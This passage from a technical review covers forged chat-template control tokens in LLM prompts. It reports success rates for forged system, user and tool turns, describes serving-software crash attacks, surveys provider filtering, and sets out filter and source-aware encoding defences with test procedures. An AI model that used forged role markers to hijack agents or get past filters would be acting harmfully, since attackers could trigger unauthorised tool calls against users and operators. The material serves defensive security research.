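The two accounts are compatible because the teams tested different effects. Ye and colleagues mostly tested whether a genuine marker around a long text stops the model from treating that text as something else. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a forged marker next to a command makes the model more likely to obey it. A marker could fail to do the first and still do the second. Running the probes on the matched and split prompts would test this directly. If the reserved ids change how the model identifies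 the speaker, the probes should assign the command different roles in the two kinds of prompt.

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) kept a command fixed but varied whether it served as an instruction or as data, and whether it was in quotation marks. A classifier trained on the model's internal states could still tell instructions from data when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks. It scored about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier using only the format scored 0.51. This is some evidence that models represent something about a text's function that neither markers nor surface style fully captures.

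*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the role probes to Qwen and Gemma models to help detect attacks in user messages, and it describes this part of its work as exploratory. The scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 on the same scale. The probes are therefore somewhat informative outside the original experiments, but not enough for an operator to rely on them alone.

### Limits of the measurements

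The fixed-text comparison requires control over token ids, so customers of a closed model that accepts only text can't run it. Its results come from open-weight models, all of modest size except GLM-4.5, and don't show how the largest closed models respond.

One research group produced all the identity-gap results. It fixed its main tests in advance and published its dataset, which makes the work easier to check, but the only earlier experiment on the same contrast reached the opposite conclusion. ChatInject provides the only outside comparison for the success rates. On GLM-4.5's direct-harm cases, the group's 71.5 percent rate for reserved markers matches the ChatInject result. On Qwen3-8B, the group's rate was 84.8 percent, compared with 65.9 percent in ChatInject, which used a hosted service whose tokenization outsiders could not inspect.

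The tools in both benchmarks were also simulated. A real agent may require a person's approval, lack the tool the attacker wants it to use, or read far longer documents. An operator can get a more relevant estimate by testing with the product's own system prompt, tools and typical documents, and replacing dangerous actions with harmless ones.

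## What providers filter, and why

The company that hosts a model and the developers of its serving software determine whether a forged marker reaches the model as reserved ids. Some refuse control tokens typed as text, some encode them as subwords, and others pass them through as real control tokens. Open-source projects publish their code, but outsiders usually have to infer how a hosted service handles these tokens from its behaviour.

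### Warnings and early filters

*ChatML and the ChatGPT API* (Rickard, 2023), published the day after OpenAI introduced ChatML in March 2023, reproduces the version of the format that keeps control tokens separate from text. Developers couldn't yet use this version through OpenAI's interface, though the company's Greg Brockman had hinted that they eventually would. OpenAI had compared the single-string version to SQL injection by 1 December 2023 at the latest, when edwardzjl saved a copy of the warning.

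Microsoft had a more pressing reason to warn its customers, because developers on its Azure cloud could send the first version of GPT-3.5 Turbo a single string they had assembled themselves, including the markers. Microsoft advised them to keep end users from including special tokens in their input and to check that each finished prompt followed the ChatML format. But the sample program just below this advice does neither. It pastes each user's message between the markers unchanged, so an application that copied it would have been open to forged markers. Microsoft retired that model version for standard deployment in February 2025 and now recommends interfaces that take a list of messages.

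Meta built a filter into its reference code for Llama 2 in 2023. If a message contained one of the tags that mark user or system text, the program returned an error instead of the model's reply. Refusing the message made sense because the tags were ordinary text with no reserved token ids, so no encoder could distinguish a typed tag from a genuine one.

Formats with real control tokens also let developers encode the text of each message separately from those tokens. Meta's encoder for Llama 3, Mistral's mistral-common library and OpenAI's Harmony library for gpt-oss all do this and insert the reserved token IDs themselves. A marker typed by a user then reaches the model as subwords, and the user can still discuss it.

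Many developers use Hugging Face's Transformers library instead. It has offered `split_special_tokens` since version 4.32.0, released in August 2023, according to Willison. *Token Injection*, a talk by Ding, Xu and colleagues at Black Hat Europe in December 2025, puts the share of open models that use the option at about 0 percent. They don't explain how they counted, but they say the figure is low because serving software won't start with the option on. A more basic problem is that if the software encodes the whole rendered prompt at once, the option splits the template's own markers along with the forged ones.

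### What serving software does with typed markers

The best direct evidence comes from Zhan and colleagues' test of vLLM 0.11.0. They placed each of six chat and tool markers in a user message and in a tool result, and all six reached the model as reserved ids in both places. With this version's normal settings, the tokenizer therefore gave operators no protection against these markers.

Version 0.11.0 is now old because vLLM had reached 0.20.0 by May 2026. Version 0.20.0 fixed a crash caused by typed control tokens, but the published descriptions of the fix cover only image and video processing. They leave open whether vLLM still passes typed role markers through, so an operator of a newer version needs to inspect the token ids to find out.

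The developers of llama.cpp, a program popular with people who run models on their own computers, have addressed the problem more directly. They previously used a template library called Minja, whose developers warn that people use it at their own risk and list fixing the "glaring" prompt injection risks of chat templates as a non-goal. Its replacement, documented in llama.cpp build 7965, labels each piece of text that came from user input, so that other software can recognise control tokens in the template's text but ignore them in the user's.

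These labels have no effect until a program turns them on and uses them when it encodes the prompt. The documentation says that llama.cpp's own server "can" use them, but not whether it does. Some templates also build a control token from the role name in the request. When labelling is on, the engine treats that name as user input, so the genuine control token may not work. This could be one reason to leave the feature optional.

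Ollama, another program for running models locally, formats the prompt for its users. OpenAI tells people who run gpt-oss through Ollama or a hosted interface that they don't need to worry about the harmony format. The safety of typed markers then depends on whether Ollama or the host uses an encoder that separates them from the template's markers.

### Crashes shown at Black Hat Europe

Ding and colleagues showed that control tokens can also stop the serving software. Their requests contained only text, but the software treated some of that text as control tokens and looked for accompanying data that did not exist, a case it did not check for. vLLM and Ollama failed after a single request. The first request left NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM in a faulty state, and the second crashed it.

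Some of the open-source programs the researchers tested stopped entirely, while others failed only for the user who sent the request. Stopping entirely is much more serious because one copy of the software often serves hundreds of people. The researchers also demonstrated failures on hosted platforms, including Microsoft Azure, Google Vertex AI and OpenRouter. OpenRouter forwards requests to other companies, so the failure there may have happened on one of their servers.

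They reported the problem in July and August 2025. By the time of the talk, they listed it as fixed at Google and Microsoft, in NVIDIA's hosted service, and in vLLM. The developers of SGLang, Ollama, Hugging Face's serving software, TGI, and NVIDIA's open-source engine, TensorRT-LLM, had not responded. Meta classed the problem as "self-DoS", meaning that senders could interrupt only their own service. The developers of MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, said it was not a vulnerability. That position is easier to defend for software that people mostly run on their own Macs than for a shared server.

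The date of the vLLM fix is less clear. CVE's *vLLM* (2026), an entry published on 12 May 2026 in the public catalogue of software flaws, lists every version from 0.6.1 until just before 0.20.0 as affected, but Ding and colleagues had called the problem fixed five months earlier. An earlier repair may have been incomplete, or the two sources may have used "fixed" differently. It is safer for operators who serve models that accept images or video to assume that any version older than 0.20.0 is vulnerable.

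The official accounts also differ on how serious the flaw is. PyPA's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (2026), from the group that maintains Python's packaging tools, calls the severity high in its text but scores it 6.5 out of 10, which is medium. The text says that an attacker needs no login, but the score is based on an attacker with a low level of access. Depending on the installation, the server either returns an error or loses a worker process until somebody restarts it. The day after the CVE entry appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

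The CVE record classifies the flaw as a failure to check a list index before using it. Developers can fix this without changing how the tokenizer treats user text, so a server that no longer crashes may still convert forged role markers into reserved token IDs.

Ding and colleagues also built an automated testing tool to search for ways to read or alter other users' conversations, which would be worse than a crash. It found none, but this doesn't rule out such an attack, because they had no access to the services' internal code. They called for deeper research. Their evidence supports a risk to availability, but not to confidentiality.

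### The record by product

The crash attack depended on software treating typed text as control tokens, so the affected hosted services must have let such text through in 2025. These control tokens did not mark roles, but a tokenizer normally handles role markers in the same way.

davedean's test of Pony Alpha provides similar evidence. Each GLM control token typed as text counted as one token, so OpenRouter had forwarded the text unchanged and the host had encoded it as reserved ids, unless the host counted tokens separately from the model's actual input.

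OpenAI's public rules don't specify whether its own service filters control tokens. In its Model Spec, OpenAI says that the application always sets a message's role and the model never generates it. This protects the message's role label but doesn't cover control tokens typed inside the message's text. Zhan and colleagues mention that some hosted services reject text containing control tokens, for example with a check in OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, but they don't name the services.

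In the table below, "documented" means that the developer's code or notes, or an official advisory, describe the behaviour. "Unknown" means that the provider's treatment of typed control tokens has not been established, so it may still filter them.

| Product | Treatment of typed control tokens | Version or date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 reference code | Refuses messages that contain role tags | 2023 | Documented |
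| Llama 3 encoder, mistral-common | Encode them as ordinary text | 2024 | Documented |
| Harmony library | Encodes them as ordinary text | 2025 | Documented |
| vLLM, role and tool markers | Passes them on as reserved ids | 0.11.0 | Tested by outsiders |
| vLLM, image and video processing | Could crash | 0.6.1 to 0.19.1; fixed in 0.20.0 | Documented |
| llama.cpp | Can label user text for separate encoding; use by its server unknown | Build 7965 | Documented |
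| SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama, TGI | Could fail; treatment of role markers unknown | Reported August 2025; no response by the talk | Tested by outsiders |
| OpenAI's hosted service | Unknown | Model Spec of May 2024 covers roles only | Unknown |
| Azure, raw ChatML prompts | Left filtering to the customer | Model version 0301, retired February 2025 | Documented |
| Azure, NVIDIA's hosted service | Could fail; treatment of role markers unknown | Reported August 2025; since fixed | Tested by outsiders |
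| Google Vertex AI | Could fail; treatment of role markers unknown | Reported July 2025; since fixed | Tested by outsiders |
| OpenRouter, for Pony Alpha | Apparently forwarded them, and the host used reserved ids | February 2026 | Tested by outsiders |
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral's hosted service | Unknown | | Unknown |

A buyer can't safely assume that an entry for one product applies to another. For instance, Mistral's library shows how Mistral's own encoder treats typed markers, but a third party hosting a Mistral model may use a different encoder.

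### Forged instructions

Developers most often cite forged instructions as their reason for filtering. In its ChatML notes, OpenAI compared this risk to SQL injection. The llama.cpp developers give the example of a user who forges a system message claiming to be an administrator, then asks for a secret. Microsoft said only that developers needed protections to use ChatML safely.

An outside contributor proposed making this a recognised type of software weakness. stevechristeycoley (2025) posted the proposal, *Improper Neutralization of Reserved Special Tokens in AI Instruction Streams*, to CWE, a public catalogue of weakness types. The proposal warns that forged tokens could trigger unauthorised tool calls, bypass safety rules and let users pose as the system or developer. It is at the initial review stage in the available copy, so it represents the contributor's view, not a CWE decision.

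The proposal contains no measurements, but the agent tests by Zhan and colleagues support its concern about tool calls. Forged instructions are therefore a strong reason to filter, though the benefit to an operator depends on the model. For example, the effect on Qwen3-8B was small with reasoning on.

### Broken conversations

Control tokens can disrupt a conversation even without an attacker. A programmer may paste a tokenizer file into a chat and ask what it does, or a company may ask a model to summarise logs that contain rendered prompts. If the tokenizer converts an end-of-text string in that input into the real token, the model receives a sequence unlike its training examples, with what Karpathy called "undefined outcomes".

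Control tokens can also cut replies short. Microsoft advised developers to stop generation at the end-of-turn marker, and its sample code has the software watch for that marker as text. If a user asked how ChatML works and the model quoted the marker in its answer, the software could cut the answer off there. Filtering the user's message wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the model could still write the marker even if the message didn't contain it.

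The model's own earlier output can also cause problems. vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.engine.chat_template_safety* describes a repair for Qwen 3.6, which sometimes opens a reasoning block and writes a tool call before closing it. The server closes the block before rendering the conversation again, so that the tool call stays out of the reasoning. Both this developer and Microsoft, which advised checking the finished prompt, document a need for well-formed conversations. Other providers plausibly filter user text for the same reason, but this is an inference.

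None of these sources measures how often ordinary users run into the problem. For a coding assistant, this could easily be more common than attacks. Refusing every message that contains a control token would prevent the malformed prompt, but it would also block the programmer with the tokenizer file.

### Crashes

The vLLM advisories give this reason explicitly, and Ding and colleagues recommend removing special tokens from input to prevent crashes. The evidence is direct because the researchers made the software fail. But a filter should not be the only protection. The engine also has to check that the data it needs exists, because a fault elsewhere in the software could cause the same mismatch even if no one typed a control token. Filtering helps most when an operator can't update the engine yet.

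### Concealing the model

A filter can also make a model slightly harder to identify, because it removes the differences in token count that appear when users type control tokens. OpenAI withdrew its ChatML file and left the token format out of the Model Spec, but neither decision shows that it filters user text to hide a model's identity. OpenAI said it left the format out of the Model Spec because the document deals with whole messages instead of tokens.

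Hiding a model's identity is also a weak reason to filter control tokens, because ordinary text was enough to match Ox Alpha to the GLM family. Pony Alpha's host had an obvious interest in keeping its model's identity secret, yet it appears to have let GLM's control tokens through.

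## How to choose a filter and where to place it

An operator who wants to keep typed markers from reaching the model as reserved ids has to decide what to do with them and where in the software to do it. A filter in the wrong place can break every conversation.

### Four ways to treat a typed marker

Suppose a user of a Qwen3 model finds ChatML's turn-opening marker in a log file and asks what it means. Without a filter, the model receives "What does", then the single token ID that opens a turn, then "mean?" where a role name should be. The operator can handle the marker in four ways.

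| Operation | What the model receives | What the user loses | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the request | Nothing | The answer, and the use of any document that contains a marker | Short fields, such as names and addresses |
| Delete the marker | "What does mean?" | The subject of the question, often without notice | Text whose exact wording matters little, such as reviews to sort |
| Replace it with a visible substitute | "What does [marker removed] mean?" | The exact characters | Services that can change the text but not the ids |
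| Encode it as subwords | The question as typed, with the marker as six ordinary tokens | No text | Services that control the tokenizer, above all those for programmers |

A company that sends text to someone else's model can use only the first three, because the provider's tokenizer chooses the ids.

Rejecting input that contains control tokens is simple, but it can stop legitimate work. In the bug report *[Bug][Severe]: Disallowed special token found*, quan-ngo-ts describes asking the coding agent Auggie to view a source file that contained ChatML's end-of-turn marker. The agent stopped with an error. An attacker could presumably stop such an agent by putting a marker in a file or web page that it will read.

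quan-ngo-ts suggested filtering the special tokens out of tool results instead. The agent would then keep running, but it would have an inaccurate copy of the file. If it edited that copy and saved it, the marker would disappear from the user's program.

A substitute can be a placeholder or a similar-looking spelling, such as one in full-width characters. People can still read the similar-looking spelling, but a program that compares characters exactly will not match it to the original.

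### How the operations affect attacks

Yang and colleagues repeated their user-message attacks with every operation except rejection. The table gives attack success rates in percent. In the last three rows, the system message also warned the model to treat the user's message as data.

| Attack | No filter | Delete | Placeholder | Similar characters | Subwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged user turn, five models | 99.9 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
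| Forged system turn, five models | 46.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result, two models | 33.1 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 7.4 |
| Forged user turn with warning, Llama 3.1 8B | 98.3 | 45.3 | 23.6 | 54.1 | 50.0 |
| Forged user turn with warning, Ministral 3 8B | 99.0 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| Forged tool result with warning, Qwen3.8 27B | 53.4 | 51.0 | 22.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

Deletion weakens a forged user turn more than re-encoding does, probably because it also removes the text that looks like a turn boundary. Re-encoding works best against forged tool results, though nearly all of that improvement comes from Qwen3.8. Without the warning, the placeholder oddly raised the success rate of a forged tool result on Ministral from 0 to 76.7 percent.

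Every operation raised the forged system turn's success rate on average. On Llama 3.1, re-encoding raised it from 25.7 to 90.9 percent. Yang and colleagues point out that re-encoding leaves the forged text inside the live user turn, where the model may be more likely to follow it.

Zhan and colleagues found the opposite on the same model. When the forged system turn was in a tool result, re-encoding blocked more than half of the attacks. The two tests also used attacks with different wording and different requests, so location alone may not explain the difference. But an operator can't assume that removing reserved ids always lowers the attack rate. The reasons to use re-encoding are its results in tool output and that it keeps the user's text intact.

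### The switches in tiktoken and Hugging Face

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, rejects typed markers by default. Its encoding function raises an error if the text contains any token on the `disallowed_special` list, which normally covers all special tokens. A second list, `allowed_special`, contains the tokens that the function may turn into reserved ids. If both lists are empty, tiktoken encodes the markers as ordinary text. For example, GPT-2's end-of-text marker becomes seven ids instead of the single id 50256.

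The same library can therefore reject markers, re-encode them or let them through, so an auditor has to read the call to find out which. The error can also appear in unexpected places, because some programs call tiktoken only to count the tokens in a prompt.

PyTorch's torchtune leaves both lists empty. A comment in its code warns developers to use the function only on strings without special tokens, because it would turn genuine markers into ordinary text too. The program has to add those markers by id.

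The corresponding switch in Hugging Face's tokenizers, `split_special_tokens`, splits markers into ordinary tokens instead of rejecting them. Because it would also split the template's own markers, an operator should turn it on only when encoding the text of a message.

The library's standard template function does not replace a filter, although Willison had hoped it might. Yang and colleagues tested 256 chat tokenizers from popular open models, and the function turned a typed marker into a reserved id with 99.6 percent of them.

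### Why deletion has to repeat

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a deletion filter for applications that combine a developer's instruction with someone else's data. The system marks the two parts with its own reserved tokens and uses a model trained on that format. The filter deletes the spelling of every reserved token from the data before the system joins the parts.

One round of deletion is not enough. If a filter removes "cat" from "cacatt", the remaining letters form "cat" again. If the filter searches for several markers in turn, deleting one can also form another that it has already searched for.

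The StruQ filter therefore repeats its deletions until the text is the same before and after a round. The loop must end because every deletion shortens the text. None of the listed strings can remain, since the last round would have removed them.

The filter also deletes pairs of hash signs, because Chen and colleagues found that an attacker could use them in place of a real marker with some success. One likely reason is that the marker's vector started as a copy of the vector for three hash signs before training adjusted it. But many documents use hash signs for headings, so the filter can damage text unrelated to chat templates.

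Deletion also makes the original text unrecoverable. As Zhan and colleagues note, the StruQ filter gives the same output for a marker as for an empty string.

### Where the filter has to go

A filter has to reject, delete or replace markers in each message or tool result before the template adds its own. Once the template has run, the prompt also contains genuine markers, and a filter that deleted every marker would remove the structure of the conversation.

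If a user's message forges a system turn, the rendered prompt may be identical, character for character, to that of a real conversation with an extra system message. When it is, no filter can tell the two apart from the rendered prompt alone.

Telephone companies once had a similar problem, as Chen and colleagues recount. When a caller hung up, an early payphone signaled the switch by sending a 2600 Hz tone over the line that carried the caller's voice. People discovered that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone and used it to make free calls. The companies fixed this by sending voice and control signals through separate channels, so no sound a caller made could act as a command.

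For a chat model, the equivalent is to keep track of where each piece of text came from until the tokenizer has encoded it. Mistral AI's library does this most directly, converting the request straight to token ids. The Transformers library first builds a string, even when a single call both renders and encodes, so it doesn't keep the sources separate.

llama.cpp keeps the string but can label the user's text. The labels survive when a template simply places two strings next to each other, but other operations are less safe. If a template joins the items of a list into one string, the documentation says that the result counts as user input only if every part did. A template that mixed its own text with a user's in this way could make the user's text look trusted.

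Developers must also decide which text to trust. An application may paste a user's name or a customer's review into the system message, so a message's role doesn't establish who wrote all of its text. The model's earlier replies need the same care. If the model quotes the marker while explaining it, the template will render that reply again with the user's next question, and the quoted marker could become a reserved id.

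### Source-aware encoding, step by step

Zhan and colleagues call their method source-aware encoding. It needs no extra training and works as follows.

1. Divide the prompt by source. In their tests, this gave a trusted part before the tool result, the untrusted tool result itself, and a trusted part after it.
2. Make a copy of the tokenizer for the untrusted text and remove its control-token matcher. The matcher is a table of added tokens that the tokenizer consults before it splits text into subwords. Removing all its entries also covers the tool-protocol tokens that `split_special_tokens` misses.
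3. Keep the tokenizer's other stages. One stage standardises characters, another cuts the text into smaller pieces and represents them as bytes, and the last merges bytes into subwords by fixed rules.
4. Encode each part with its own tokenizer, join the ids in their original order and send them to the model as ids.

The third step is easy to get wrong. A developer might try to avoid the matcher by calling the merging stage directly, but this drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for emoji. The mistake can go unnoticed in testing because control tokens written in plain English letters and punctuation still come out correctly.

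In the fourth step, the software must not turn the ids back into text before they reach the model, or a second tokenizer will restore the reserved ids.

Encoding the parts separately can slightly change the tokens where they meet. For instance, many tokenizers merge a space with the word after it, but they can't if the space belongs to the template and the word to the user. Zhan and colleagues tested separate encoding on ordinary injections without control tokens, with 120 cases for each model. It added at most one token to the prompt on Qwen3-8B and none on Llama 3.1.

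Yang and colleagues avoid this boundary by dividing the prompt differently. They run the template with a placeholder for each message, so every control token in the result must come from the template. They write those tokens directly as ids, put the messages back, and encode all the text between two control tokens in one piece without the matcher. No message from the developer, the user or a tool can then produce a reserved id, so the operator doesn't have to decide which of them to trust.

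This method works only if the template treats the placeholder as it would treat the real message. Some templates may inspect the message and change their output, so an operator should compare the method's ids with the normal ones on harmless conversations. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the two sets of ids were identical for every attack-free prompt on all five models.

### Reserved ids inside the base vocabulary

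Removing the matcher is enough when all reserved ids lie outside the base vocabulary, the part that the merging rules can produce. Every model Zhan and colleagues served met this condition. But Kimi K2 has five tool-protocol ids inside its base vocabulary, so the merging rules alone don't guarantee that typed text will avoid them.

For such models, the researchers replace the merging stage with a search. They number the positions between the bytes of the text from 0 to $n$. A vocabulary entry that matches the bytes between positions $i$ and $j$ forms a link from $i$ to $j$. They delete every link that has a reserved id and look for the shortest remaining path from 0 to $n$. Each link on that path becomes one token.

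For example, suppose a vocabulary contains "a", "b", "c", "ab", and a reserved token spelled "abc". The tokenizer might normally encode the text "abc" as the reserved token. Without that option, the shortest encoding is "ab" followed by "c", which represents the same text with two ordinary tokens.

A search for the fewest tokens that encode the text without reserved ids always finds a result, because the vocabulary contains every single byte. On Kimi K2, the search excluded all five reserved ids and reproduced the original text exactly. It may still split ordinary words differently from normal merging, which doesn't always choose the fewest tokens. An operator could limit this by using the search only when normal merging produces a reserved id.

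### The cost to ordinary use

When untrusted text contains no control tokens, source-aware encoding should give the same token ids as the normal tokenizer. Zhan and colleagues checked this on 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks, and on 17 from InjecAgent. No token changed on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 or GLM-4.5. They did not check Kimi K2.

In three runs of 57 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, agents completed 69.0 percent of the tasks with the defence and 64.9 percent without it. The difference was not significant in any run. The defended agents did better by 7.0 and 8.8 percentage points in two runs and worse by 3.5 points in the other.

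The difference is probably ordinary variation between runs, not evidence that the defence improves an agent, because the tool outputs from these groups of tasks kept the same tokens. The task test couldn't reliably detect a change of less than about 13.6 points, so it could have missed a moderate loss. The unchanged tokens are better evidence than the task scores that ordinary use doesn't suffer.

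Yang and colleagues' results agree. Average accuracy on their three text tasks was 89.1 percent with normal encoding and 88.9 percent with their own. Four of the five models scored the same either way, and the researchers attribute the small difference on gpt-oss-20b to random variation.

### Users who work with chat templates

Source-aware encoding changes the token ids, as intended, but keeps the text intact, so users can still debug templates, document them or search logs for attacks.

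To measure the benefit, Yang and colleagues gave models short blocks of text containing the models' own control tokens. The models had to copy the block, name the first control token, count the control tokens, or replace each one with "REDACTED". The table gives the percentage of correct answers across five models.

| Treatment | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
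| No filter | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Delete | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Placeholder | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Similar characters | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Subwords | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

These users have problems even without a filter, because a model that tries to copy an end-of-turn marker may generate the real token and end its reply. It can write the same characters as subwords without ending the reply.

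Subwords do better mainly on tasks that need the marker's exact spelling. They did only slightly better than similar characters at counting and worse than either substitute at redaction, perhaps because a substitute makes the markers easier to find or replace. Even with subwords, the models got about 40 percent of the answers wrong, so programmers should check any template the models copy.

The blocks were synthetic, and the test doesn't show how often such text occurs in real use.

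A service that can change only the text could replace each marker with a unique placeholder, record the original, and restore it in the reply or the saved file. The agent could then edit the file without deleting its markers, though it still couldn't answer questions about their spelling. A user with a simple question, such as what a ChatML marker means, can write the marker's name without the punctuation, and the filter will normally leave it alone.

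## How to check that a filter works

Someone who runs the model can check a filter by inspecting the token ids that a typed marker produces. A log isn't enough, because it contains the same characters whether the marker became a reserved id or ordinary subwords. A customer of a hosted service sees only the token count, which is weaker evidence.

### Preparing the test

The operator starts by listing every control token with its id, using the files the service loads. The list should include the tokens for tool calls, reasoning, images and video, whether or not the developer declared them special. Copying the list from the filter's configuration would leave out the tokens the filter misses.

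A test script that looks only for ids above the base vocabulary would miss Kimi K2's five tool-protocol ids.

The operator also lists every channel through which outside text enters the prompt, including user messages and tool results. Applications may also paste documents or customers' names into the system message, and the model's earlier replies can quote a marker. Tool descriptions are easy to forget, but an agent that connects to another company's tools has text in its prompt that its own developer didn't write. Different code may handle each channel, so a filter that works in one may fail in another.

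The test then puts one control token in one channel at a time. Thirty tokens and five channels make 150 cases, which run quickly because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

### Reading the ids

Each case needs two prompts that differ in one place, where one has the typed control token and the other has an ordinary word. The template's genuine markers appear in both. If $C_r$ is the number of times that reserved id $r$ occurs in a prompt, a working filter gives

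$$C_r(\text{typed token}) - C_r(\text{ordinary word}) = 0$$

for every reserved id, not just the id of the token in that case.

A test should count the ids rather than only check whether they are present. A Qwen3 prompt with a system message and a question already contains three genuine turn-opening tokens. If the filter lets a typed copy through, there are four, but a script that only checks for the token gives the same result in both cases.

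vLLM offers two ways to get the ids. According to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, versions from 0.10.2 onwards accept a setting called `return_token_ids`, which adds the prompt's ids, as they stand after the template has run, to the normal reply. vLLM also has a tokenize endpoint, which takes the messages, tools and template settings and returns the ids without generating a reply.

The endpoint is quicker for the 300 prompts that 150 cases need, but its result applies to the live service only if both use the same tools and settings. An operator should therefore repeat some cases as real requests with `return_token_ids` on. If the filter is a separate program in front of vLLM, the test requests have to go through that program too.

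Encoding the logged text again cannot replace a record of the ids the model received, because the auditor's tokenizer may produce different ones. Decoding the ids can also mislead, because Hugging Face's library has an option to skip special tokens, which can leave a reserved id out of the decoded text even though it was in the prompt.

In the same library, the setting `add_special_tokens` controls only whether the tokenizer adds tokens of its own, such as a start-of-text token. Turning it off doesn't filter markers that a user types. According to the documentation, passing `split_special_tokens` changes the tokenizer's internal state, so a program that uses one tokenizer for both messages and templates should check that the genuine markers still have their reserved ids in the next request.

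The operator should first run the whole test with the filter off. Each typed token should then produce its reserved id. If one doesn't, the tester may have misspelled it, or the software may already encode messages separately. The template may also have dropped the text, as some templates do with the reasoning in earlier replies. Putting a recognisable word on each side of the typed token makes dropped text easy to spot. Zhan and colleagues ran a similar check on every case, confirming that the version meant to contain reserved ids did contain them.

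With the filter on, the expected result depends on how the filter handles markers. Re-encoding should leave the typed text unchanged, while rejection should return an error before the model runs. Deletion and substitution should keep the words on either side of the marker. A deletion filter must also handle nested markers, where removing one marker forms another.

Testing image and video placeholders requires a separate copy of the server, because the placeholder flaw in older versions of vLLM could cause the test to stop the service.

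### Text that a faulty encoder damages

An encoder can exclude every reserved id and still damage ordinary text. Zhan and colleagues' example encoder skips straight to the tokenizer's merging stage and loses leading spaces, some accents and emoji.

Byte-level tokenizers normally convert text to bytes before merging, and write each byte as a printable character. English letters, angle brackets and vertical bars stay the same, but a space becomes a different character and an emoji becomes several. If the text skips this conversion, the merging stage can drop characters missing from its vocabulary without raising an error. Typed control tokens consist almost entirely of characters that the conversion leaves unchanged, so a test containing only control tokens can pass despite this fault.

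The test set should therefore also include these strings:

- a line that begins with several spaces, such as indented Python code
- an accented letter written as one character, and the same letter followed by a separate accent character
- a message that consists of a single emoji
- a sentence in each language that the product's users write

Lost leading spaces could change what a Python program does, because indentation is part of the language's grammar.

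For text without control tokens, the operator should compare the token ids produced with the filter to those from the normal tokenizer. This is more reliable than decoding the ids back into text, because some tokenizers deliberately combine a letter and its accent into one character, so the decoded text can differ from the original even when the filter works. Running the comparison on a few hundred real documents from the product can also reveal problems that the test set doesn't cover.

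Small differences at the boundary between a message and the template are not necessarily faults. With llama.cpp's labels, for example, a space that the template puts before a message becomes a separate token. The operator can accept such a difference after checking that it occurs only at the boundary.

### Tokens that the Hugging Face switch skips

Filters probably miss tool-protocol tokens more often than any others, because Hugging Face's `split_special_tokens` switch skips those that the developer didn't declare special, without giving an error.

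Zhan and colleagues measured this with a census of chat models on Hugging Face. They went through the site's text-generation models in order of downloads and kept the first 400 that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. Many of these models behave identically because they share a tokenizer, so they grouped the models into 67 configurations.

They encoded every added token with the switch off and on, and recorded those that stayed a single id both times. They then put each token's spelling in a message and checked whether its id reached the finished prompt. In 33 of the 67 configurations, covering 255 of the 400 models (64 percent), between 1 and 19 tool-protocol tokens got through, with a median of 4. Four models also let a role marker through.

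The count is a minimum because it excludes any token that the template already writes into the same prompt. An attacker may still be able to add another copy of that token. Counting ids as described above would detect the extra copy.

The next table gives the results for some well-known models. Its last column includes the tokens that mark reasoning.

| Models | Added tokens the switch leaves whole | Tool-protocol tokens among them |
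|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 | 14 | 10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7 | 7 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3, seven models | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 |

A zero means that the switch covers every added token of that model. A service running the model may still be unsafe, because the switch is off by default. The census measures only what the switch would miss if operators used it, and Ding and colleagues' estimate suggests that almost no operators do.

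To test whether the missed tokens matter, Zhan and colleagues built a forged block from tool-protocol tokens alone. The block ends the real tool result and begins a fake second one. They measured the identity gap, in percentage points, on InjecAgent's direct-harm cases. This gap is the part of the attack success that depends on the reserved ids.

| Model | Gap with a forged system turn | Gap with the forged tool result | How much less often the forged tool result succeeded |
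|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4 | 11.7 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.7 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 60.2 | 15.7 | 50.7 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 58.8 | 9.4 | 45.2 |

The gap on the tool channel was between 9 and 20 points for all four models. On Qwen3-8B, two further samples of cases gave gaps of 9.7 and 10.3 points.

The last column compares the two attacks with their reserved ids intact. The forged tool result was weaker on every model. Subtracting this column from the success rates in the main experiment gives a rough estimate of how often the forged tool result succeeded. On GLM-4.5 it succeeded about 21 percent of the time, and about three quarters of those successes depended on the reserved ids. On Qwen3-8B it succeeded about 60 percent of the time, but only about a fifth of those successes depended on them.

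The switch therefore stops much of the more dangerous attack on GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS but does not stop a weaker one. On the two Qwen models, the attack it does not stop is slightly stronger than the one it does.

Declaring the missing tokens special would make the switch apply to them, but software that strips special tokens from replies could then break the agent's tool calls. Source-aware encoding avoids this problem because it changes only how the tokenizer treats untrusted text.

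### What a hosted service's token count shows

Customers of a hosted service can't see the ids, but they can find how many tokens the marker adds by comparing the token counts of the same message with and without it. They then compare that difference with the number of subwords the model's published tokenizer produces for the marker, which is six for Qwen3's turn-opening marker.

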